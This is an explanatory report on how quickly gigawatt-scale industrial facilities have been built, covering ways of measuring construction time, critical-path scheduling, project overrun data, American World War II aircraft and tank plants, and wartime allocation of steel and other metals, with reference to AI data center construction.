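# Historical precedents for building gigawatt-scale industrial facilities quickly

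## How construction speed is measured, and how much a gigawatt is

Large industrial facilities such as power stations, refineries and factories usually take several years to build. Since 1940 a few have been built in a fraction of that time, many of them because a government at war or short of electricity needed them urgently. These cases may help show how quickly companies could build the data centers they use to train and run AI models, the largest of which now draw about a gigawatt of electricity. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks these sites through satellite images and permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt, though the shortest figure is a company's own projection. The open question is whether builders could go much faster if a government treated the job as an emergency.

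A builder can halve a project's reported construction time by starting the clock late and stopping it early, without building any faster. Many celebrated records are partly due to this.

### A gigawatt generated and a gigawatt consumed

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which something produces or uses energy. A gigawatt is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts. A typical American nuclear reactor produces about a gigawatt, according to *How Much Power Does A Nuclear Reactor Produce?* (Mueller, 2021). Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt would serve around a million American homes. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA, 2025) estimates 750 to 1,000 homes per megawatt, or 750,000 to a million per gigawatt. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

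A gigawatt reactor generates that much power, while a gigawatt data center consumes it, so the two have different requirements. A power station needs fuel or its equivalent, and a line to carry the electricity away. A data center needs another supplier with a gigawatt to spare at its site, or its owner must build a power station as well.

A gigawatt of generating capacity usually produces less than a gigawatt on average. A plant's capacity factor is the share of its maximum possible output that it actually produces. Our World in Data's *A sense of units and scale for electrical energy production and consumption* gives the example of a 1,000-megawatt plant, which could produce at most 24,000 megawatt-hours in a day. At a capacity factor of 80 percent, it produces 19,200 megawatt-hours, the same as a steady 800 megawatts. The Department of Energy's *How Much Power is 1 Gigawatt?* (2024) equates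 a gigawatt with 294 average land-based wind turbines, but that figure is based on their maximum ratings, which turbines reach only in a strong wind. A data center that runs day and night near its limit therefore needs more than a gigawatt of generating capacity for each gigawatt it draws.

Data centers also have two power figures, which press reports often confuse. Facility power is the electricity that the whole site can draw. IT power is the part that reaches the computers, and most of the difference goes to cooling. Epoch AI puts the usual ratio of facility power to IT power at about 1.3, so a site with a gigawatt of facility power has roughly 770 megawatts for computing. In November 2026, the largest site that Epoch AI tracked, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. At Epoch AI's default ratio of 1.2 for Amazon, the whole facility could draw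 about 1.24 gigawatts. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so the date on which a campus crossed the gigawatt line is also uncertain.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Lead time is the time from a stated start to a stated finish. The start may be the decision to build, the signing of the contract, or groundbreaking. The finish may be first output, when the facility first makes any of its product or draws any of its working load, or full capacity, when it runs reliably at its design output.

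The owners of a hypothetical plant decide to build in month 0, sign the main contract in month 8 and break ground in month 14. The plant makes its first product in month 32 and reaches full capacity in month 50.

| Clock starts at | Lead time to first output | Lead time to full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 32 months | 50 months |
| Contract | 24 months | 42 months |
| Groundbreaking | 18 months | 36 months |

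The plant's owners can correctly advertise that it was built in a year and a half, even though a critic could also be right that it took more than four years, because the table includes different measures of construction time. A second plant that "took two years" might be faster or slower than this one, depending on which measure the two years refers to.

Tesla's battery factory in Nevada shows why a single figure for construction time can be unreliable. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg 2021) reports that Tesla began building it in late 2014 and designed it as 21 blocks, each of which could start work as soon as it was ready. A first portion was producing home batteries by the third quarter of 2015, less than a year after construction began. At the grand opening in July 2016, three blocks were complete, about 14 percent of the planned size. Mass production of battery cells followed in January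 2017, and in 2021 Flyvbjerg still described the factory as under construction. He considers it a success because Tesla earned money from the early blocks while it built the later ones.

Industries rarely measure construction time the same way. For nuclear reactors, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Terms in PRIS Reports* defines the start of construction as the first major pour of concrete for the base of the reactor building, which excludes all earlier site work. It also distinguishes the first connection to the grid from commercial operation, which comes after a period of trial operation. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) reports that large dams take an average of 8.6 years to build, excluding the feasibility studies, environmental reviews and political negotiations that come first.

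Epoch AI measures a data center's construction time from the first visible land clearing or construction. Where it has no better evidence, it assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Its gigawatt date is when a campus can draw a gigawatt in total, even if half the planned buildings have not been built. The search for land, the wait for a grid connection and the ordering of equipment may all have happened before the measured period. A data center's two years can't be compared directly with a reactor's six, because the two figures cover different stages of the work.

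### The critical path

Some tasks on a building site can be done at the same time, while others can't start until earlier ones are finished. The critical path is the longest chain of tasks that must be done in sequence, and its length sets the earliest possible finish. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, turned this idea into a method for planning large engineering jobs, and it is now standard. *Ten Best Practices*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), tells auditors of federal programs to check every schedule for a valid critical path.

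Suppose a small data center needs two chains of work, both of which can begin on the same day.

- Building: clear the site (3 months), put up the shell (8 months), install cooling and wiring (5 months). Total: 16 months.
- Power: wait for transformers from the factory (20 months), install them (3 months), test and connect (1 month). Total: 24 months.

The data center opens in month 24 because it needs both chains. The building chain has 8 months of float, the time a task can slip without delaying the project. If the owner hires twice as many crews and cuts the time for the shell from 8 months to 4, the building chain falls to 12 months, but the data center still opens in month 24. The owner has paid extra for a finished building that sits without power for a year.

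Halving the wait for transformers does bring the opening forward, to month 16. The power chain shrinks by ten months, from 24 to 14, but the owner gains only eight because the building chain is now the longer of the two. Extra crews are now worth hiring, since finishing the shell in 4 months would move the opening to month 14. GAO's *Best Practice 6* warns that chains just short of critical tend to overtake the critical one in this way, so a government that eases one bottleneck should expect to meet the next quite soon.

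The two basic ways to shorten the longest chain of tasks are to add people, money or machines to a task in the chain and to overlap tasks that would normally be done one after another. The most common overlap is between design and construction, when crews start building before the engineers have finished the drawings. Flyvbjerg regards this as notoriously high-risk, since wrong decisions multiply without a firm design and crews may have to tear out what they have built. The rework may still be worthwhile for an owner who needs the facility badly enough. Both methods work less well for long-lead equipment, such as turbines and large transformers, which buyers must order long before they need it. Adding workers on site doesn't make this equipment arrive sooner, but the buyer can order earlier or persuade a supplier to move the order up the queue.

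### One project and a whole industry

Lead time describes a single project. The build rate describes an industry: how much capacity it completes per year across all its projects. When work runs at a steady pace, a simple equation connects them:

build rate = capacity under construction ÷ lead time

An industry with a lead time of three years completes 4 gigawatts a year if it keeps 12 gigawatts under construction, and 8 a year if it keeps 24 under construction, though each project still takes three years. Reactors in China regularly take five to six years to build, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Definitions of capacity categories*. An industry with that lead time can finish a reactor every few weeks if it has enough under construction.

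People who call for an emergency effort often have in mind both finishing a single site sooner and raising the national build rate, but pursuing one can hinder the other. A government can give one favored site the transformers and electricians that ten other sites were waiting for. The favored site then opens early and the other ten open late, so the country may end the year with no more capacity than it would have had anyway. Raising the build rate takes more factories and more trained people, and it takes time to build the factories and train the people.

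### Why famous projects mislead

People remember fast projects for their speed. Suppose a hundred owners try to build in half the normal time and ten succeed. People write books and anniversary articles about those ten. The other ninety become ordinary late projects or stop half-built, and few people outside the industry hear of them. A reader who knows only the ten successes will think such attempts nearly always work.

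The reader is also likely to get the causes wrong. If the ten successes all overlapped design and construction, the overlap looks like the cause of their speed, even if most of the ninety did the same. This selection bias affects any list of historical records. A famous case can still establish that a given speed is possible under the conditions of its time, but estimating how likely the next builder is to match it requires a sample that includes the failures.

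The nearest thing to such a sample is a database of more than 16,000 projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues have assembled over many years. In a summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done* for the Next Big Idea Club, Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that nearly 48 percent of big projects finish on budget, but only 8.5 percent finish both on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent do both and also deliver the benefits their owners expected.

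Delays differ a great deal by type of project. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric dam, measured the time from the decision to build to the start of revenue operations and compared it with the forecast. The last column below comes from a newer and larger comparison of costs, covering 11,011 projects, in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026).

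| Project type | Projects in schedule sample | Average schedule overrun | Share finishing late | Average cost overrun (2026 data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 39 | 0% | 22% | 1% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| Roads | 963 | 20% | 71% | 15% |
| Wind power | 53 | 22% | 64% | 12% |
| Power stations burning coal, gas or oil | 124 | 36% | 76% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 42–44% | 80% | 75% |
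| Rail | 308 | 48% | 80% | 39% |
| Nuclear power | 191 | 65% | 93% | 120% |

A project planned for six years that overruns by 65 percent takes almost ten. But an overrun measures how accurate the forecast was, not how fast the project was built, so a project that was planned to take ten years and took ten has an overrun of zero. The solar figure means that developers of solar farms know how long the work will take, not necessarily that they build quickly.

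If anything, the table understates the overruns. Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* points out that Flyvbjerg includes only finished projects, so the long-overdue Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia did not count against nuclear power while it was under construction. Flyvbjerg and colleagues add that owners who keep and share good records probably manage their projects better than most. The solar and transmission samples are also small. Still, researchers at Boston University found much the same pattern. In their study, the average energy project took almost two years longer and cost 40 percent more than planned, and nuclear plants did worst.

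Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the ranking to modularity. A solar farm repeats one small part thousands of times, so crews learn quickly and a mistake in one part doesn't affect the rest, whereas most nuclear plants are one-off designs. In the 2026 data, the four types they class as modular by nature (solar, transmission, wind and pipelines) ran 12 percent over budget on average, against 54 percent for everything else. The explanation is plausible, but this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had no accepted measure of modularity and gave the label to the four types with the smallest overruns in their own table. Some gap between the groups was therefore bound to appear. Pipelines, which they classed as modular, ran 14 percent over budget on average, while roads, which they did not, ran 15 percent over.

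Data centers are not in the database yet, though Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect them to belong with the modular types. That seems right for the server halls, which a campus repeats much as a solar farm repeats its panels. But a gigawatt campus also needs substations and perhaps its own power station, and three quarters of the fuel-burning power stations in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's sample opened late. If the power supply is on the critical path, a delay to it will delay the campus, even if the modular halls are finished on time.

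## American war factories, 1940–1944

In May 1940, as German armies overran France, President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 new military aircraft. American manufacturers had built fewer than 4,000 aircraft of all kinds in 1938, largely by hand. Between January 1940 and December 1943, the floor space of American aircraft, engine and propeller factories grew from 13 million square feet to 175 million, according to the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The Army's historians recorded how long ordinary plants took as well as famous ones, so the program is better evidence about emergency construction than a list of the fastest projects would be.

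A new aircraft assembly plant took an average of 31 months to go from the start of construction to full operation, which is slower than popular accounts suggest. Some plants took three and a half years. On average, plants produced their first aircraft that the Army would accept 18 months after construction began.

| Task | Average time to full operation |
|---|---|
| Build a new assembly plant | 31 months |
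| Switch a working plant to another type of aircraft | 28 months |
| Build a new engine plant | 23 months |
| Convert a car-engine factory to aircraft engines | About 23 months |
| Enlarge a working plant | 21 months |

Converting an existing factory usually saved time, but not for engines. A car maker that converted an engine factory finished no sooner than a company that built a new one, because both had to wait for special machinery, which took about as long to make as a new plant took to build. Machinery also cost more than buildings. It accounted for 61 percent of what the Army Air Forces spent on plants, compared with 35 percent for constructing and altering buildings.

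When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorized since June 1940 had produced a plane. Production through the first year of the war relied on older factories, which their owners had enlarged in the meantime.

### How the government paid

The first delay came from manufacturers refusing to sign contracts, even though the money was available. In the summer of 1940 Congress gave the Army $400 million for 4,000 planes, but seven weeks later the War Department had signed contracts for only 33 of them. On 28 June Congress had cut the profit manufacturers could make on aircraft from 12 percent of cost to 8 percent, and they could not predict wages or material prices for models they had never mass-produced. They also objected to the tax rules. They said they would need 16 to 20 years to deduct the cost of a factory from their taxable profits, while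 the emergency might end much sooner and leave them with plants that nobody needed.

In early October, Congress replaced the fixed limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off emergency plants over five years. On a $10 million factory, a company could deduct $2 million a year instead of about half a million. These changes came nearly five months after Roosevelt's request, and lead times measured from groundbreaking don't include those months.

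To use part of the delay, the War Department authorized manufacturers on 15 August to buy materials, tools, dies and jigs (the frames that hold parts in position during assembly) before they had contracts. Together these items cost more than the buildings, and some took many months to make. Ford gambled by breaking ground for an aircraft-engine plant before it had the contract, Time magazine reported that autumn.

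Most wartime aircraft contracts were cost-plus with a fixed fee, according to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), a study of aircraft plants. The government repaid a manufacturer's audited costs and added a fee for each aircraft, negotiated beforehand. Work could begin before anyone knew what the aircraft would cost, and a manufacturer could not raise its fee by padding its expenses. But it also had little reason to economize, since the government kept most of any savings.

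Even after the tax change, many companies and banks would not pay for factories that might stand idle in peacetime. The government responded mainly through the Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a Depression-era federal lender. The Defense Plant Corporation typically paid for a plant, kept ownership and leased it to a private company. Under another type of contract, the company or its bank paid first and the government repaid the full cost in up to five annual installments. The government then took ownership unless the company wanted to buy the plant. The government provided 89 percent of the $3.84 billion spent on aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

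The Army used a similar arrangement for tanks and ammunition, which were made in government-owned, contractor-operated plants. A company with manufacturing experience could help design and run such a plant without risking its own capital on how long the war would last. The Navy found that the companies operating its plants preferred solid, permanent buildings. According to the Naval Historical Center's *Building the Navy's Bases in World War II*, Navy engineers often had to steer them toward plain wooden frames and substitute materials.

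### Buildings designed for speed

Albert Kahn, a Detroit architect, had designed car factories for more than thirty years when the war began. Around 1940 his office handled a tenth of all private industrial construction in the United States, according to Time's *Building One Man Boom*. His typical factory had a single storey and a steel frame made of identical bays. The frame carried the roof, so the outer walls could be light panels of glass, brick or metal. Builders could extend the building by adding bays, and could install machinery at one end while still putting up the other.

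R. Christopher Goodwin & Associates' *Historic Context for Department of Defense (DoD) World War II Permanent Construction* (1997) says that Kahn began each project with a meeting of the client and the firm's specialists, who charted the flow of work through the factory before deciding the building's shape. During the war, Kahn and other architects reused whole designs and changed only what the site or the manufacturing process required.

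As steel became scarce and the government rationed it, designers turned to concrete and timber. The largest of the concrete factories was the Dodge Chicago plant, where Chrysler's Dodge division made engines for the B-29 bomber. Kahn's firm designed it with 19 buildings, and the main one covered 82 acres. The complex had as much floor space as the entire American aircraft-engine industry had at the start of 1941.

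Concrete is normally slower to build with than steel, because carpenters must build a mold, or form, for each section and take it apart once the concrete has hardened. The contractor at the Dodge Chicago plant used forms that could roll. According to a wartime photograph caption held by the Detroit Public Library, crews took seven days to roll a form into place, set it, pour the concrete and let it dry, and could then move the form to its next position in eight minutes. The site had more than 60 such forms, most over 120 feet long. The library's *Workers constructing Dodge Chicago plant* shows crews building the main hall from both ends at once.

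Construction began in June 1942 and continued around the clock, with more than 16,000 workers and 150 railroad cars of stone, sand and cement arriving every day, according to WTTW's *Ford City Mall*. The first engines came off the line by January 1944, about 19 months after groundbreaking. That was fast for a plant of this size, but not far from the 23 months an average engine plant took to reach full operation. The rolling forms sped up the concrete work, but not the delivery of machine tools or the design of the engine, which Chrysler had to change more than 6,000 times during the war.

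### Willow Run, from contract to a bomber an hour

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, is the best-known American war factory and one of the best documented. The government paid for it, and Ford ran it to build the B-24, a four-engine bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft. Most of the dates below come from a published *Chronology* of the plant, but those for the first steel and the start of production come from a local newspaper article by Sherman.

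| Date | Event | Time since groundbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 1941 | Army sends Ford letters of intent | – |
| 18 April 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 0 |
| Early May 1941 | First steel beams arrive | 2 weeks |
| November 1941 | Plant starts production, at first only of parts | 7 months |
| 10 September 1942 | First complete B-24 | 17 months |
| March 1944 | One B-24 every 63 minutes | 35 months |

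Some accounts give a shorter time, such as the 14 months from groundbreaking to the first bomber in The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame*. But the Army Air Forces history also dates the start of Ford's deliveries to September 1942, which supports the longer figure.

Ford therefore needed seven months to start making parts and another 28 to reach the famous rate of about one bomber an hour. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* dates that rate to April 1944, when the plant produced 453 aircraft in 468 working hours, running two nine-hour shifts six days a week. Counting nights and Sundays, it averaged one every 95 minutes. The Army Air Forces history gives a lower peak of 428 bombers, in August 1944.

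A bomber an hour was also more than the Army had planned for in the spring of 1941, when it asked for 200 complete aircraft a month and parts for another 150. But Ford repeatedly failed to meet the Army's own schedules, and on 11 August 1943, almost 28 months after groundbreaking, the Army Air Forces confronted the company about the delays. The next month, officers suggested that the government take over the plant's management. Ford completed 6,791 bombers at Willow Run but delivered only about 1,300 of them before 1944.

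The drawings caused some of the delay. Consolidated had built its aircraft in small numbers, with skilled foremen who could fill in what the plans left out. Ford found drawings for only about 80 percent of the aircraft, and some of those contradicted one another. Its engineers redrew everything, turning 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow. The Washtenaw Voice reports that this work took four months, and some of it was probably done during construction.

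Tooling took longer. The bomber had more than a million parts, and nearly 1,000 people worked on designing the tools, according to Sherman. Ford stamped parts with hard steel dies, which were precise and long-lasting but expensive to alter. Its method assumed a fixed design, as in a car plant, but the Army kept improving the bomber in response to combat. It issued eight design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, and more followed after production began. Each change could make tools obsolete and interrupt the line.

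Ford also had to find and train workers. The plant had 22,435 employees in June 1942 and 42,506 a year later, many of them new to factory work. Ford and the government had expected workers to commute. In August 1942 state police evicted workers who were camping near the plant. The first public housing for the plant's workers opened in February 1943, 22 months after groundbreaking. In April 1943 Ford agreed to send some of the work to other manufacturers. By June 1944, a few months after the peak in production, employment had fallen to 28,411.

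### Seven months to a tank

Chrysler produced the first tank at the Detroit Tank Arsenal about seven months after construction began, compared with 17 months to first output at Willow Run. According to R. Christopher Goodwin & Associates, the contract was dated 15 August 1940 and construction started on 11 September. The first tank left the assembly line in April 1941. Large-scale production soon followed, though the account gives no date for full capacity.

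Chrysler's engineers had never seen a tank before taking the job. The Army was also replacing the model it had asked them to build, and it signed the contract before the new design was complete. One engineer stayed near the Army's proving ground in Maryland and rushed drawings to Detroit or telephoned the details. When the ground froze in January 1941, builders closed off a third of the unfinished factory and moved a locomotive inside, using its steam to thaw the soil so they could pour the floor. Meanwhile, they installed machinery in the finished part.

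Both Chrysler and Ford overlapped design and construction, so that does not explain why Chrysler was so much quicker. The tank plant's smaller size probably helped. Its main building had 690,000 square feet, about a ninth of the floor area of the Dodge Chicago complex. The arsenal mainly assembled components made by other factories. Ford tried to make far more of its bomber on site and gave up part of that plan in 1943. A tank was also more like the heavy machinery that car companies knew, while a bomber required thin aluminum, unfamiliar joints and very little excess weight.

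Shipyards could also start early, because they could begin building ships before the whole yard was ready. Work on the Hingham shipyard in Massachusetts began in February 1942, and its first keel was laid that June. Design and construction of the yard at Port Newark, New Jersey, began in January 1942. The yard had its first ship in the water by October but was not complete until September 1943. Tesla's battery factory in Nevada was also in use long before it was finished.

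### What had to exist beforehand

New factories were useful only if there were already designs ready to produce in them. Most American combat aircraft of the war took two to three years from the start of design to the fifth aircraft. Nearly all then took more than another year to go from the fifth to the 500th, including those made by companies with long experience of mass production. An entirely new aircraft therefore needed at least three years, and often four, before it was available in quantity. Nearly every type the United States produced in large numbers was in design before June 1940, a year and a half before Pearl Harbor.

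Foreign customers gave the industry another head start. By the end of June 1940, Britain and France had committed $72 million to enlarging American aircraft plants and speeding up production. The Army Air Forces history estimates that their spending brought forward the peak of American production by as much as a year. A project that began in 1941 with trained managers, suppliers and an enlarged engine industry would look quicker than one that had to develop them.

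The United States did not prepare well enough for a rubber shortage. By April 1942, Japan had cut off almost all natural rubber to the country, which had practically no domestic source. The danger was known beforehand, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, and the government could have reduced it by stockpiling rubber, growing guayule (a desert shrub that contains rubber) or producing synthetic rubber. It built most of its synthetic rubber industry only after losing the natural supply, and the shortage hurt factories and the armed forces in the meantime.

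A data center avoids much of the wait between a factory's fifth unit and its 500th, because its computers arrive ready-made. Its owner still depends on earlier investment by the companies that make chips, transformers and turbines. If those companies have no spare capacity, they may have to expand their factories before they can fill an emergency order.

### What the hurry cost

The government built more plants than it could use. In December 1942 the four new bomber plants at Omaha, Tulsa, Fort Worth and Kansas City were running at a fifth of capacity or less, mostly because they were still starting up. A year later the country clearly had more munitions plants than it needed. One aircraft factory in New Orleans cost more than $23 million and completed two planes before the war ended. The Army took over 84 farms in Minnesota for an explosives plant, stopped construction in April 1943 and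 got only a little powder from it in 1945.

Design changes also required a lot of extra labor. To keep production lines moving, the Army accepted standard aircraft and flew them to separate modification centers, where crews fitted the latest equipment. A part that a factory worker could install in minutes might take hundreds of hours to fit to a finished plane. These centers accounted for between a quarter and half of all the labor that went into military aircraft.

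Economists disagree about whether wartime pressure made industry more efficient. Boeing cut the labor needed to assemble a B-17 bomber from more than 140,000 hours in 1941 to fewer than 20,000 in 1944. But the Army tended to give orders to plants it expected to perform well, so large orders may have raised productivity, or expected productivity may have led the Army to place the orders.

Ilzetzki tried to separate the two using monthly records from 61 aircraft plants. The Army chose between plants based on their efficiency, but its choice between bombers and fighters depended mainly on the war. Ilzetzki therefore measured military demand for each production line by the output of similar aircraft at all other plants. When demand rose by 1 percent, total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital used) rose by about a third of a percent on the average line. In the following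 year, the gains were 60 to 100 percent larger at plants already working close to their limits.

Those plants could not meet new orders just by adding another shift. They moved faster from building aircraft one at a time to using production lines, sent more work to subcontractors and did more to limit absenteeism. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, has the same conclusion.

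Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, found the opposite trend in manufacturing as a whole. Total factor productivity grew by about 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941, then fell by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, a total loss of about 9 percent. From 1941 to 1945, it fell by 5.1 percent a year. Field blames the sudden switch to unfamiliar products, along with shortages, hoarding and stoppages while factories waited for materials.

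Productivity can rise on every production line and still fall overall. Suppose a factory cuts the labor for one bomber from 100 hours to 50. It then switches to a larger model worth two of the old ones, and cuts the labor for that from 300 hours to 120. The factory now spends 60 hours on the equivalent of one old bomber, up from 50 before the switch.

Whether productivity rose depends on how much the new model is worth. If the larger bomber counts as three old ones instead of two, the figure drops to 40 hours and productivity has risen. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, acknowledges this problem with the real B-29, which cost about three times as much as a B-24. There was no market price to show how much of the difference reflected a better aircraft, so the estimates for the war years are uncertain. Field considers the comparison between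 1941 and 1948 more reliable because both were essentially peacetime years, though the economist Robert Gordon is unconvinced. Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, calls the case persuasively argued.

Both findings are probably right about what they measure. Ilzetzki's results suggest that builders who are short of capacity and receive repeated orders for the same product will find faster ways to make it. Field's results suggest that the wider economy can become less efficient at the same time, especially if the government keeps changing its requirements and takes materials from other producers to meet them.

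## How wartime controls shared out materials, labor and electricity, 1941–1944

After Pearl Harbor, American war production ran short of materials rather than money. Congress appropriated almost $100 billion within six months, and the armed services placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942. According to *Defensive War*, part of the government's official history of wartime administration, these contracts were worth more than the whole economy had ever produced in a year. The country did not have enough steel, copper, aluminum, or parts such as valves and motors to fill all the orders, so somebody had to decide which ones would wait.

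The War Production Board, a civilian agency that Roosevelt created in January 1942, allocated materials. Its chairman, Donald Nelson, a former executive at the retailer Sears, controlled materials, factories and priorities. But he let the Army and Navy keep placing their own contracts because he thought a change would slow production. The services could therefore place orders that required more materials than the board had.

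### Priority ratings

The board inherited a system of priority ratings, dating from the summer of 1940, that let some customers be served before others.

1. A government office rated each military contract by its importance to the war.
2. The contractor could put the same rating on its own orders for any materials and parts it thought it needed.
3. Every producer had to fill higher-rated orders before lower-rated ones, whichever had arrived first.

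The first priority ratings were A, B and C, each with ten grades, with A-1 the highest. A-1 soon became common. According to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), an official who gave a contract a lower rating risked blame if it finished late, and contractors were just as ready to put A-1 on everything they bought. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. They later added AA ratings above those, and AAA above AA.

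The new ratings did not produce more steel. If a mill can make 100 tons a month and has 60 tons of A-1 orders, every A-1 customer gets its steel that month. If the A-1 orders grow to 140 tons, 40 tons must wait, and the rating doesn't determine which orders those are. Ratings also had no expiry date and little connection to the amount of material available, and officials came to call a high rating a "hunting license".

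Producers usually filled orders with the same rating by date of arrival, so the Navy might receive electrical equipment for ships that were a year from launch while the Army waited for parts it needed immediately. In some shipyards, officials found steel that workers could not use for 18 months, at a time when the Navy urgently needed escort vessels. By June 1942, manufacturers were sending in as many as 130,000 priority applications a week. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same official history, reports that shortages briefly closed scores, perhaps hundreds, of production lines that summer and fall.

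In mid-1942 the board tried to replace the ratings with the Production Requirements Plan. Each large user of metal reported its orders, stocks and needs, and the board decided how much it could buy. The reports uncovered large hidden stocks. But the board had too few people to decide for thousands of plants at once, and the Army, which had built up its own system of ratings, opposed the plan.

### The feasibility dispute

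The armed services asked for more than the economy could produce, so no method of sharing could have met their demands in full. Robert Nathan, an economist who chaired the board's planning committee, and his colleague Simon Kuznets showed this using national accounts, then a new technique. They compared the military's plans with the country's total output and labor force, allowing for what civilians needed to live on (Edelstein 2001, *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*).

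In January 1942 the board added up the services' programs for that year and got about $60 billion, though its list was incomplete. It estimated that the economy could produce about $40 billion. Actual production was roughly $44 billion, about 10 percent above the board's estimate but well below the services' programs. On 6 October Nathan told the board that the programs for 1943 came to $115 billion and were impossible.

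The planning committee argued that impossible targets reduced useful output. Factories were ahead of schedule on easy-to-make items and behind on difficult ones, but a weapon needed both. Suppose fourteen vessels each need 10 tons of steel and the Navy has only 100 tons. Dividing the steel equally gives each vessel about 7 tons, so none is finished, but if the Navy cancels four vessels, it can finish the other ten.

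General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organization, rejected the analysis. At later meetings of the board, generals, admirals and civilian officials of the armed services defended their programs and demanded that the board stop production of various civilian goods instead. But they also began to revise their plans. Nelson, with Roosevelt's support, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to reduce the total.

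The Army had already cut its supply program for 1942 from $62 billion in February to $45 billion in April and $38 billion in May. The program rose to $40 billion in September, then fell to $31 billion on 12 November, close to what manufacturers delivered that year. For 1943, the War Production Board later counted about $80 billion of munitions, military construction and new war plants. That was far below $115 billion, though the Board's measure may not match Nathan's exactly.

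New factories used up steel and machinery that existing factories needed. The planning committee warned in mid-March 1942 that the country was building more plants than it could use, and repeated the warning in May and June. In April, Order L-41 prohibited further expansion without the board's approval, but approval was automatic for projects that the armed services requested. The board still stopped some of them, including a shipyard for the boatbuilder Higgins. It also set up a committee to cut back plants that could not start producing by mid-1943.

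From the middle of 1942, companies and the government started far fewer new plants. Construction began to fall about six months later, when most of the war plants were complete. The main exceptions were plants for aviation gasoline and synthetic rubber. *Defensive War* attributes the drop in new starts more to shortages and persuasion than to formal controls. The drop came too late to prevent the surplus munitions plants of 1943.

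### Rationing metal by quantity

On 2 November 1942 the board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which finally replaced the ratings for metals. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the board from the Army-Navy Munitions Board, designed it with advice from British officials. The plan gave each buyer a definite ration instead of giving each order a place in a queue, as the priority ratings had done. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) applied the plan to steel, copper and aluminum and left other materials under the priority system.

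Each of seven government agencies, including the Army, the Navy and an office for civilian supplies, told the board how much metal its program required. The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment, which it could not exceed. An agency that received less than it requested had to reduce its program. Here is a simplified example, in which 100 tons of steel are available and every product needs 10 tons.

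| Agency | Request | Allotment | Products it can finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 60 tons | 40 tons | 4 |
| Army | 50 tons | 40 tons | 4 |
| Civilian supply | 30 tons | 20 tons | 2 |
| Total | 140 tons | 100 tons | 10 |

The Navy now gives its 40 tons to a shipyard, together with an allotment number that works like a ration ticket. The shipyard keeps 32 tons for hulls and passes 8 to an engine maker, which keeps 5 and passes 3 to a foundry. All three send the number to a steel mill with their orders, and together they can buy only 40 tons. Cheating was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

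For the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel. The board expected a supply of 15.4 million tons but allotted about 16.7 million, possibly to keep pressure on the mills. The agencies passed only 15.9 million tons on to their main contractors, partly because they had overstated their needs.

Even with metal rationing, a shipyard could have enough steel but too few valves. The board was already scheduling the production of some scarce components, such as compressors and jewel bearings, and in February 1943 it extended this control to more components under a single set of rules. It could "freeze" a factory's schedule so that new high-priority orders did not interrupt work in progress, and it could move orders from overloaded factories to others with spare capacity. Buyers needed permission to order the most critical components.

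Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that the Controlled Materials Plan began too late to explain the rise in American munitions production that many historians credit to it, from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943 at constant prices. The plan began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when monthly munitions production was already at 86 percent of its wartime peak. Using statistical tests, they found no clear acceleration afterward. They suggest that production rose when it did mostly because factories take time to build, and because high profits and wages drew companies and workers into war production.

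Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that manufacturers changed their behavior as soon as they heard of the plan, because the board had little credibility by then and a company that expected strict rationing had good reason to hoard steel. Their evidence is strong against the plan as the cause of the boom, but weaker against controls in general. Well before July 1943, the services had cut their programs and the board had discouraged new plants, and those decisions may have relieved much of the shortage the plan was meant to solve.

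The controls also took a long time to set up. The Controlled Materials Plan took eight months to go from announcement to full effect, and finding experienced staff was a major difficulty. According to *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the American effort, the government took from August 1939 to May 1943 to settle on its final set of mobilization agencies.

### Workers and civilian goods

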